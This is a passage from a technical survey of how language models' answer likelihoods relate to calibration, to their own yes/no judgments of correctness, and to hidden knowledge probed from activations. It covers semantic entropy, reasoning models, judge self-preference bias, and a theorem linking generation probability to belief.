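Models built from the same Mistral base model suggest that the type of post-training affects calibration. Their developers made one version by fine-tuning on example responses and another by adding direct preference optimization. The base model and the version fine-tuned only on examples were fairly well calibrated, while the version with preference optimization was clearly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this, since fine-tuning on examples still minimizes a prediction loss, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

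Nakkiran and colleagues also tested foresight directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. The test covered 15 combinations of model and response style on GSM8K. Most of the badly calibrated combinations used reasoning prompts, so other differences between reasoning and direct answers could also explain the trend.

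In the loss argument, "accuracy" means agreement with the answers in the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer incorrectly. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on that test when the model could see lettered options, perhaps because choosing from a list draws less on what people usually write. The theory also covers only the model's top answer. If the classes have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it does not guarantee that the second answer is right 20% of the time.

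Calibration on short answers also does not carry over to long texts. As a model writes, its uncertainty per token is known to rise above its average loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that this mismatch shrank only slightly as models grew from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

### Semantic entropy and the single-answer shortcut

The share of the largest class ignores how the remaining probability is divided. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses all the classes:

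$$H(C \mid x) = -\sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\,\log P(k \mid x)$$

If three answers have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If the 30% outside the top answer is instead split evenly among 30 answers, the entropy rises to 1.63 nats, though the confidence in the top answer is still 70%. Entropy is useful for flagging questions on which a model has no settled answer. But it isn't a probability of being right, so we can test how well it ranks answers, but can test its calibration only after converting it to a probability.

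Both measures require many samples. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the likelihood of one answer is enough. They start from scoring rules, which grade a forecast against what happens. If the rule is the log of the probability given to the outcome, a model's uncertainty about its own output is the entropy over all strings. If the rule only checks whether the outcome was the forecaster's top choice, the uncertainty is 1 − p(y* | x), where y* is the mode. That takes one probability instead of an average over many. Finding the mode is impractical, so they use minus the log-likelihood of the greedy answer:

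$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They compared this score with five sampling methods, each using ten samples, on six models and three question sets. The score had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings and averaged 0.721. The best sampling method, a form of semantic entropy that only counts how many samples fall in each class, averaged 0.707.

The single-answer score's lead is small and depends on the style of the answers. When models replied in full sentences, the score beat that form of semantic entropy for three models and lost for the other three. For short phrases, its average AUROC was about 0.83 with a word-overlap grader, the kind Santilli and colleagues found unreliable, and 0.72 with a language model as judge. The derivation is also about the mode, the most likely output, which is often empty or repetitive for longer text. The greedy answer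 may therefore work better than the mode it is supposed to approximate.

The disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues is narrower than it seems. Applied to classes of answers instead of strings, the same top-choice rule gives 1 minus the share of the largest class, and that share is what Nakkiran and colleagues use as confidence. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge this version but leave it to later work because it needs several samples. For a one-word answer, the string holds most of its class's probability, so little is lost by using the string's likelihood instead. A sentence's likelihood can be thousands of times lower than its class's probability and still rank questions well, as long as the gap is a similar factor for each question. AUROC can't detect that error, but a calibration test would. Each question in these experiments also had a single graded answer, so the result doesn't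 show that likelihood can be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

### Reasoning models

The theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning or answers that are hard to foresee, and models trained to reason before answering involve both. Work from 2026 shows how the likelihood of the final answer becomes uninformative in these models.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. They measured ranking on the same scale as Vashurin and colleagues, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. These are the results for versions of Qwen3-VL 8B on visual mathematics:

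| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by the answer's likelihood | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With reasoning, accuracy rose, but the answer's likelihood no longer helped identify which answers were right. Welch and colleagues' explanation, which Althoubi's results also suggested, is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model states it. To test this, they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and scored the answer again. On general-knowledge questions, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without any reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the test is good evidence for their explanation. Agreement wasn't always the better choice, though. Its score fell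 by half or more on photographs of pets, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

Reinforcement learning adds a separate push toward certainty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers. On competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but a product over a long solution could hardly average 0.88, so the figure is probably normalized in some way.)

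The reward is highest whenever all the probability is on correct responses, however it is divided among them, so they overstate the case when they argue that it must all be on one. But the reward does favour certainty when the model is unsure which response is correct, as in the first section's example of the biased coin.

Post-training can worsen or improve calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports a calibration error on TriviaQA of 0.156 for a model trained only with reinforcement learning, 0.042 higher than the error of the model it started from. For another model, fine-tuned on examples before reinforcement learning, the error fell from 0.146 to 0.120.

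The broadest comparison comes from Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, for 36 combinations of model and dataset:

| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length-normalized likelihood, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
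| Length-normalized likelihood, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 other samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Whole-response likelihood, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.647 |

The last row shows that calibration can improve when ranking does not. Zollo and colleagues drew two responses to each of 400 ungraded questions and recorded whether their answers agreed. Each result, scored 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, is a noisy estimate of the share of the model's answers that fall in the first answer's class, but it is correct on average. They then fitted a rising step function from likelihood to agreement. This cut the calibration error by about two thirds but did not improve the ranking, since relabelling a score can't add information to it. The function also depended on the questions used to fit it. When they fitted it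 on one mathematics set and used it on another, the calibration error was 0.140, worse than the raw likelihood's 0.101.

Agreement had an error of 0.037 on mathematics, against 0.144 on factual questions. The low error on mathematics is consistent with the theory, under which calibration isn't guaranteed when a model reasons but can still occur. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw underconfidence shrink as models approached perfect accuracy. A model that is nearly always right and nearly always agrees with itself will look calibrated whatever the mechanism.

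Agreement's advantage over the alternatives depends on the set-up. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found that, with eight samples on mathematics, agreement ranked answers slightly worse (AUROC 0.79) than stated confidence did (0.81). Averaging the two signals gave 0.84 with two samples. Zollo and colleagues, who found stated confidence weak, used different prompts, models and sample sizes, so neither ranking is likely to be general. In one of Del and colleagues' models, agreement was a weaker signal after long reasoning than after short answers that used the same total number of tokens.

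Some researchers now train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and for agreement among its samples that tracks correctness. *CALIBER* (2026) has a model state its confidence before reasoning, when it should match how often the model solves that question, and again afterwards, when it should match the chance that the answer it reached is correct.

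## What models generate and what they judge correct

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct. To compare those probabilities with the model's own judgment, researchers have to ask the model whether an answer is correct and check its response against the likelihood it assigns to that answer.

### Two scores that should agree

The generator-validator gap is how much a model's generator scores (the log-probabilities of answers) disagree with its validator scores (the log-odds of "yes" when the model is asked whether those answers are correct).

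In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues had models answer questions and then judge those answers, to measure how often the two responses contradicted each other. Even the best models of the time often gave contradictory responses. Fine-tuning on cases where the answer and the judgment agreed made models more consistent on six tasks. It also improved the answers, the judgments or both, although the training used no correctness labels.

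A test limited to a model's own top answers leaves out every less likely candidate, and a model that says yes to everything would pass it. *RankAlign* therefore defines the gap as a correlation over all candidates, likely or unlikely, right or wrong. Its generator score is the log-odds of A, the first token of the answer:

$$s_G(x, y) = \log \frac{p(A \mid x)}{1 - p(A \mid x)}$$

This is almost the same as the log-probability when the token is improbable. Using one token removes most of the effect of length, but common words still score higher than rare ones.

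The small base model Gemma-2-2B shows mismatches between generation and judgment in both directions. It answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it is unlikely to finish "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", and that pair ranks 554th in the whole set by generator score. After "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of", its most likely next word is "fruit", yet it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. The poodle answers needn't reflect conflicting beliefs, since people normally finish that sentence with "dog", and a dog is a mammal. The olive answers do conflict, unless the model uses the botanical sense of "fruit" in one prompt and the culinary sense in the other.

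These are the correlations for Gemma-2-2B before any extra training:

| Task | All candidates | Right ones only | Wrong ones only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category membership (poodle, mammal) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Word substitution in a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Trivia questions | – | 0.19 | – |
| Last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | – |

The first column is higher because both scores partly separate right candidates from wrong ones. Among right answers alone, likelihood is only somewhat correlated with the model's confidence that the answer is correct. The correlation is weak on trivia and nearly disappears when the task is to predict the last word of a passage. A narrow range of verdicts also lowers a correlation, so the drop overstates how much the scores disagree. The figures pool candidates for different prompts, so they don't measure how well the scores agree on different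 answers to the same question. Perfect correlation may not be the right target either. Rodriguez and colleagues later derived how the two probabilities should relate in a consistent model.

*RankAlign* also trains the gap away. It takes two question-answer pairs, w and l, where w has the clearly higher generator score, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big)$$

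Here σ is the logistic function and β sets how sensitive the loss is to a difference. The loss falls as "Yes" becomes more likely for w than for l, so training makes the verdicts follow the likelihoods. On category membership, the correlation between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the verdicts became slightly less accurate, with their AUROC falling from 0.970 to 0.935. Training the likelihoods to follow the verdicts instead closed less of the gap but left the verdicts more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.956.

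### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman and colleagues compared likelihood and verdicts across answers to the same question. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 factual questions, which asked who someone married, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for or who wrote a book. For each question they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. The correct answer didn't come up for 64% of questions on average, and in those cases they added it. Another language model marked each candidate right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

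They scored every candidate in four ways: by its probability, by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, by P(True), and by a probe on the model's internal activations. If R is the set of right candidates for a question q and W the set of wrong ones, the model's knowledge according to a score s is the share of pairs that s puts in the right order:

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in R} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[s(q,a) > s(q,b)\right]$$

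This is a within-question AUROC, except that ties count as failures.

In all twelve combinations of model and question type, P(True) beat both likelihood scores and the probe beat P(True). The probe's relative lead over the best other score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The lead was smallest for Llama because its P(True) was already much better than its likelihood scores.

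One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Correct | Probability | Geometric mean | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
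| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model assigns BMW by far the highest likelihood. Dividing by length makes the ranking slightly worse, because it moves the longer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) is high for "Volvo Buses", which none of the 1,000 samples contained, but it is also above 0.9 for BMW, BMW Group and Volvo. The model therefore judges contradictory answers correct, which is possible because it evaluates each one separately.

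The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though it gives even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. It is a linear classifier that reads the model's activations after the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. For each question, they used the model's correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature. The probe's success doesn't show that the model endorses the right answers, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. Gemma evidently didn't use it on the Volvo question, where it endorsed BMW with a confident "True" even though that information could have improved its verdict.

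Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, meaning that an internal score ranks answers better than every score based on output probabilities. They could test only a few output-based scores, so a better-worded verification prompt might narrow the gap. Prompt wording is a less likely explanation for the 7.2% of questions on which the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. For these questions, low likelihood didn't mean that the model lacked the information.

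The practical benefit was smaller than the 40% suggests. This is how often each way of choosing among the 1,000 samples gave a correct answer, averaged over the three models:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Likeliest answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
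| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The likeliest sample was correct far more often than a random one, unlike in most of Zenn and Geiping's within-question tests. The answers here are short names, which leaves less room for variation in wording. A score can also do badly on K and still be good for choosing an answer, because K counts every correct wording equally, while choosing an answer requires only one correct wording to rank first. Part of P(True)'s advantage on K must therefore come from not penalizing correct answers for unusual wording, rather than from greater factual knowledge.

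### Deciding when to answer

A system that can detect its bad answers could output "I don't know" instead. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared likelihoods with the model's own verdicts as ways to identify them. They sampled four answers to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, then had the model both choose among the lettered answers and judge whether each one was correct.

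Lettered choices introduce other problems. The model favours certain positions, so the researchers shuffled the answers and averaged the results. If several answers are right, they split the probability, just as different wordings of the same answer do. If all are wrong, the model still has to pick one, so some tests included "None of the above".

The table gives the accuracy of the top-scoring answer, and the AUROC when the same score decides which questions to answer:

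| Score | PaLM 2 accuracy | PaLM 2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed log-probability | 48.2% | 0.398 | 67.2% | 0.405 |
| Average per token | 52.8% | 0.501 | 67.2% | 0.421 |
| Choice of letter | 58.3% | 0.532 | 72.2% | 0.480 |
| Yes/no verdict | 59.1% | 0.738 | 67.8% | 0.485 |

With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the verdict was better at both tasks. Summed likelihood was worse than chance at deciding when to answer, which is unsurprising on a test built around popular misconceptions. Adding a "None of the above" option to the lettered format, and using its probability as a sign of doubt, raised that format's AUROC to 0.726.

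GPT-3's results are a reason not to generalize from that. Its verdicts didn't distinguish the questions it had answered correctly from the ones it had got wrong, and asking for a verdict barely improved its choice of answer. But choosing by letter raised its accuracy by five points, so the model could compare answers that it couldn't judge one at a time.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved when the model saw many of its own samples before judging one of them. Ren and colleagues tried a similar change, and showing the other candidates lowered PaLM 2's AUROC from 0.738 to 0.688 but raised GPT-3's from 0.485 to 0.514.

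### How facts enter and leave

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) investigated why a model can recognize an answer that it doesn't produce. They controlled what models learned by inventing 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuning eight open models only on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked each model to state a fact, to confirm it and to reject a false version.

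Models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For a time, verification was well above chance but generation was near zero, and this gap was not visible in the training loss. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in one small model.

They then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. The loss on the original sentences, which is their average log-likelihood with the sign reversed, kept rising even where the models could still verify the facts. Earlier comparisons found only that the two scores differed, whereas this intervention lowered the likelihood of statements much more than the models' endorsement of them.

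The last experiment replaced the answer to each fact. Models switched to stating the new answer, but many also kept confirming the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. This makes sense because the training data included no statement that the old answer had become false. A sharp fall in an answer's likelihood therefore doesn't show that a model has come to reject it.

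They looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using facts that receive different amounts of coverage. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. If a share α of the proposed answers is wrong, its verification accuracy is

$$U_V = (1 - \alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong})$$

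With α = 0.5, verification accuracy is 84%, compared with 50% for stating a score. But a coin toss would get 50% on verification, while guessing would get almost nothing on stating a score. Rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1, verification is 0.68 and stating a score is still about 0.5, so the gap is about half what it was in the raw percentages.

More reasoning didn't close the gap, and smaller models in the same families had wider gaps. The evidence for multi-verse states in these large models is weaker. Davidson and colleagues asked the models whether a song held a certain chart position in a given week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than the song that held the position a week earlier or later. For Gemini 3 Flash, later weeks caused about as much confusion as earlier ones, which looks more like mixing up dates than retaining an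 outdated answer. For GPT 5.4, earlier weeks caused more confusion.

### When checking is no easier

Davidson and colleagues separate factual gaps from computational and aesthetic ones. A computational gap arises where a solution is easier to check than to find. For example, someone who has failed for an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Whether every problem that is easy to check is also easy to solve is the P versus NP question, which is still open. An aesthetic gap arises where someone can recognize good work, such as good prose, without being able to produce it. Language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own.

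Code might seem an ideal case for checking, because tests settle whether a program works. But a model that only reads a program has to work out what it would do, which can be as hard as writing it. For *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and colleagues gave four 7- to 8-billion-parameter models programming tasks, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones. These are the ranges of accuracy across the models:

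| Way of choosing | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 27.5% | 30.6% |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| True/false verdict | 24–41% | 7–27% |
| Seven-level confidence rating | 25–38% | 7–41% |
| Direction in the activations | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The verdicts were unreliable, and on HumanEval the true/false version did worse than guessing for all four models. On BigCodeBench, likelihood did far worse than guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time, so something must have made the wrong programs systematically more likely.

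Authorship is a plausible cause. The correct solutions came from the benchmarks' reference programs, while other language models wrote all the wrong ones, and models tend to assign high likelihood to each other's code. The same difference could also inflate the accuracy in the last row. Ribeiro and colleagues find the direction by subtracting the activations for wrong programs from those for right ones, so it may partly encode who wrote the code. When they fitted it on examples where one model had written both the right and the wrong programs, accuracy became erratic, ranging from 12% to 33% on BigCodeBench and from 26% to 63% on HumanEval. The direction still improved results when they used it to choose among a model's own attempts, where authorship can't help. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about correctness, though probably less than the table suggests.

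Hard research questions make checking harder still. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, wanted to use models to screen answers to unsolved questions, so they first tested them on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged answers with 65% accuracy, which they present as a generator-validator gap. The second figure means little without the share of answers that were wrong. In their main comparison of judging methods, which used answers from five models, about 87% were wrong:

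| Method | Accuracy | Right answers approved | Approved answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 24.0% | 96.9% | 14.3% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 78.5% | 20.7% |
| Two models, repeated checks, unanimous | 85.4% | 24.6% | 40.0% |
| Always saying no | 87% | 0% | – |

By these figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved about 89% of the wrong answers and 91% of the right ones, so its approval gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right. Approval from o3 was more informative, since o3 approved about 45% of the wrong answers and 78% of the right ones. Elaborate checking made the verdicts stricter, but even the strictest method was less accurate than rejecting every answer.

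For questions that really were unsolved, people reviewed 91 of the answers that had passed a version of these checks and confirmed that ten were correct. Many of the failures cited references that don't exist. Newer models are much stronger than these, but when nearly all candidate answers are wrong, even a fairly good judge approves mostly wrong ones.

### Verdicts that lean one way

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found in *RBCorr* that 12 open models all leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no questions where each answer was correct equally often. Approving nearly everything looks like the opposite bias. The lean towards "no" was usually smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

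It can hide most of what a model knows. On a set of simple reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer 91% of the time and was right on 59%. Bhatt and Ivanova averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" over 100 questions with balanced answers, then subtracted each average from that word's log-probability on new questions. Accuracy rose to about 88%. In terms of the validator score, the correction is

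$$s_V'(x, y) = s_V(x, y) - b$$

where b is the average log-odds of "Yes" on the balanced questions. Because b is the same for every candidate, the correction changes where yes turns into no but leaves the order of the candidates alone. It can't affect an AUROC or a correlation. A biased verdict may therefore still rank answers well, and a validator score of zero isn't necessarily neutral.

The right value of b depends on the model, the questions and the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a correction as transferable if it kept at least 80% of its benefit in a new setting. Only about 22% of corrections transferred to new questions, and 10% to a new model or prompt. The kind of candidate answer probably matters too, since a model is probably more likely to approve a polished wrong answer to an exam question than to say yes to "Is 2 plus 4 equal to 4?"

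Rewording the prompt can also change the ranking, which no constant can correct. When *RankAlign* tested other phrasings of its category prompts, the correlation between generator and validator ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 for the same untrained model. Among right answers alone, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. Low agreement under one prompt may therefore be due to the prompt's wording, much as Hu and Levy argued about grammar questions.

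### Judges and predictable text

If a judge approves text partly because it is predictable, its verdicts would agree with the model's likelihoods whether or not the model had any view of the content. Agreement between the two may therefore not show that the model finds its likely answers correct.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) looked for this in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people compared two models' responses. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. A general preference for the better response can't explain that difference.

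To find out why, they measured how predictable each response was to the judge. GPT-4's interface doesn't give the necessary probabilities, so they used six open models. For each pair of responses, they compared the difference in perplexity with the judge's choice and with people's choice. Four of the six models favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did, and so did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. For the original four, whether the judge had written one of the responses made little difference. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models favour their own writing because it is familiar. But they didn't vary predictability on its own, so a quality that goes with it, such as a plain style, could be responsible.

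Later studies find a smaller role for predictability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese, even at the same difference in perplexity.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) challenges the familiarity explanation more directly. Judges gave higher scores to their own selections, but the difference was no longer significant after controls for selection quality and judge severity. Changing only a text's authorship label shifted its score. The text is equally familiar under either label, so familiarity can't explain that shift.

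A model can also make the same mistake when writing an answer and when judging it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, which can be checked by running the programs. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was right on 97% of its judgments overall, so the ratio compares small error rates. The ratio was also by far the largest for any judge, and some models showed no such bias. A model could show this pattern without any favouritism if it misread the task both when writing the program and when judging it. It would then assign a high likelihood to a wrong answer and also judge that answer correct.

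Pombal and colleagues reduced the bias, but didn't eliminate it, by taking a majority vote of judges from five model families. This helps with accurate grading but doesn't establish what one model endorses, because the verdict combines the judgments of several models. A better way to establish that is to compare answers that are about equally predictable to the model and see whether it still judges them differently.

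## Formal links between an answer's probability and its judged validity

Even a perfectly consistent speaker should show some gap between generating and judging, because it can give only one answer at a time. Rodriguez and colleagues derive how the two should relate in an idealized agent. Kalai and colleagues prove a different kind of link by using a model's likelihoods to test whether an answer is valid.

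### An agent that never says what it believes false

In the agent's world, every possible response to a question is either valid or invalid, but the agent isn't sure which are valid. It therefore assigns a probability to each possible set of valid answers. If the question is about noble gases, one set might contain all seven, and another might leave out oganesson. To answer, the agent draws a set according to these probabilities and picks one of its members. The rule that the answer must belong to the drawn set comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality.

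When the agent judges an answer y, its probability of "yes" is the total probability of the sets that contain y. Call this belief p_V. The agent can give y only if it has drawn a set that contains y, so

$$p_G(y \mid x) = p_V(y \mid x)\,u(y \mid x)$$

where u is the agent's propensity to say y if it is valid, averaged over the sets that contain y. Asked to name a noble gas, an agent might have these (invented) values:

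| Answer | Belief that it is valid | Propensity to say it if valid | Probability of saying it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| helium | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| oganesson | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The agent's beliefs are coherent. It is nearly certain that hydrogen is wrong and fairly confident that oganesson is right, but it is almost seven times as likely to say hydrogen because hydrogen is a much more familiar word.

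A propensity can't exceed 1, so for this agent an answer's likelihood never exceeds the belief that it is valid. Helium's likelihood of 0.475 means the belief is at least 0.475, while oganesson's 0.0009 sets almost no lower bound. Low likelihood is therefore not evidence of disbelief, even though high likelihood is evidence of belief. The lower bound is useless for long responses, because their likelihood is always tiny. If a question has exactly one valid answer and one way to word it, the propensity is 1 and likelihood equals belief.

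### Asking for a wrong answer

To recover the belief, one has to remove the propensity. Rodriguez and colleagues do this by imagining that someone asks the agent for an incorrect answer. The agent draws a set as before, but now picks something outside it, with propensity u′. The probability of giving y as a wrong answer is

$$p_{G'}(y \mid x) = \big(1 - p_V(y \mid x)\big)\,u'(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the theorem:

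$$\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} = \frac{p_V}{1 - p_V}\cdot\frac{1}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{u'}{u}$$

Every term here refers to the same question and answer. The fraction p_V / (1 − p_V) is the odds of belief, whose logarithm is the validator score. If the agent is equally inclined to say a word under either request, r is 1 and the ratio of the two probabilities equals those odds:

| Answer | Said as a right answer | Said as a wrong answer | Ratio | Odds of belief |
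| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| helium | 0.475 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 19 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 |
| oganesson | 0.0009 | 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 9 | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 |
| hydrogen | 0.006 | 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294 | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.02 |

Oganesson now ranks far above hydrogen. In logarithms, the division becomes a frequency correction, log p_G − log p_{G′}. Rodriguez and colleagues also try a version that needs less computation, which subtracts the response's log-probability without any prompt. This is similar to pointwise mutual information, which earlier work used as a heuristic. The agent model also supports this version if a response's probability without a prompt is proportional to its propensity, because dividing by that probability then leaves the belief, up to a constant.

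### What the theorem assumes

Some r makes the equation true for any positive values of the three probabilities, so only the assumption that r is close to 1 can be tested. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is difficult to check, because r involves an average over every possible set of valid answers.

The assumption fails for some questions. Suppose the agent has to name a person's birthday, so exactly one of 365 dates is valid. It always gives the date it has drawn when asked for a right answer, and picks one of the other 364 when asked for a wrong one. If it picks each of those with equal probability, r is 1/364 and the ratio overstates the odds of belief by a factor of 364. The ranking of the dates is still correct, because r is the same for all of them. So r only has to be roughly constant for ranking answers to the same question.

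The ratio may still rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If asked for something that isn't a noble gas, the agent might prefer an absurd answer such as "banana" and have a propensity of only 0.0005 to say hydrogen. Its probability of giving hydrogen as a wrong answer would then be 0.00049, and hydrogen's ratio would rise to about 12, again above oganesson's. The ratio is also hard to apply to real models because post-training rarely teaches them to give wrong answers on request.

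Language models also differ from the agent, whose verdicts all come from one coherent set of beliefs. In the earlier Volvo example, Gemma judged two rival manufacturers correct. A base model will also continue a page of folklore with a falsehood that it would reject if asked whether it was true. The theorem also treats validity as all or nothing, which fits an answer such as a birthday better than an essay.

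Training can push an answer's probability above the model's confidence that the answer is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that when a test gives no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response. Such grading favours putting nearly all the probability on the best guess, even one with only a 10% chance of being right, as with the biased coin in the first section. The same paper describes an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were asked 4,326 factual questions with prompts that stated how much credit an abstention would earn. The models abstained more often as the credit rose, so whether they answered depended on the stakes as well as on what they knew.

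### Tests without training

Rodriguez and colleagues tested both corrections on fixed sets of right and wrong responses. The tasks were following instructions (IFEval), writing short programs (HumanEval) and naming members of a category, such as a kind of fruit. They used Gemma 2 9B for two of the tasks and Gemma 4 31B for the programs. They calculated each figure within a single prompt and then averaged over prompts, so differences in difficulty between questions can't produce these results:

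| Score | IFEval: AUROC | IFEval: correlation with verdict | HumanEval: AUROC | HumanEval: correlation | Categories: AUROC | Categories: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed log-probability | 0.575 | 0.163 | 0.657 | 0.341 | 0.669 | 0.315 |
| Minus log-probability without a prompt | 0.810 | 0.440 | 0.729 | 0.224 | 0.777 | 0.500 |
| Minus log-probability as a wrong answer | 0.645 | 0.253 | 0.711 | 0.385 | 0.812 | 0.480 |

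Both corrections made likelihood better at separating right responses from wrong ones. For an IFEval prompt that asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, raw likelihood ranked the candidate emails slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.431). Subtracting the log-probability without a prompt raised the AUROC to 0.853. The theorem's correction, which takes more compute, raised it only to 0.645.

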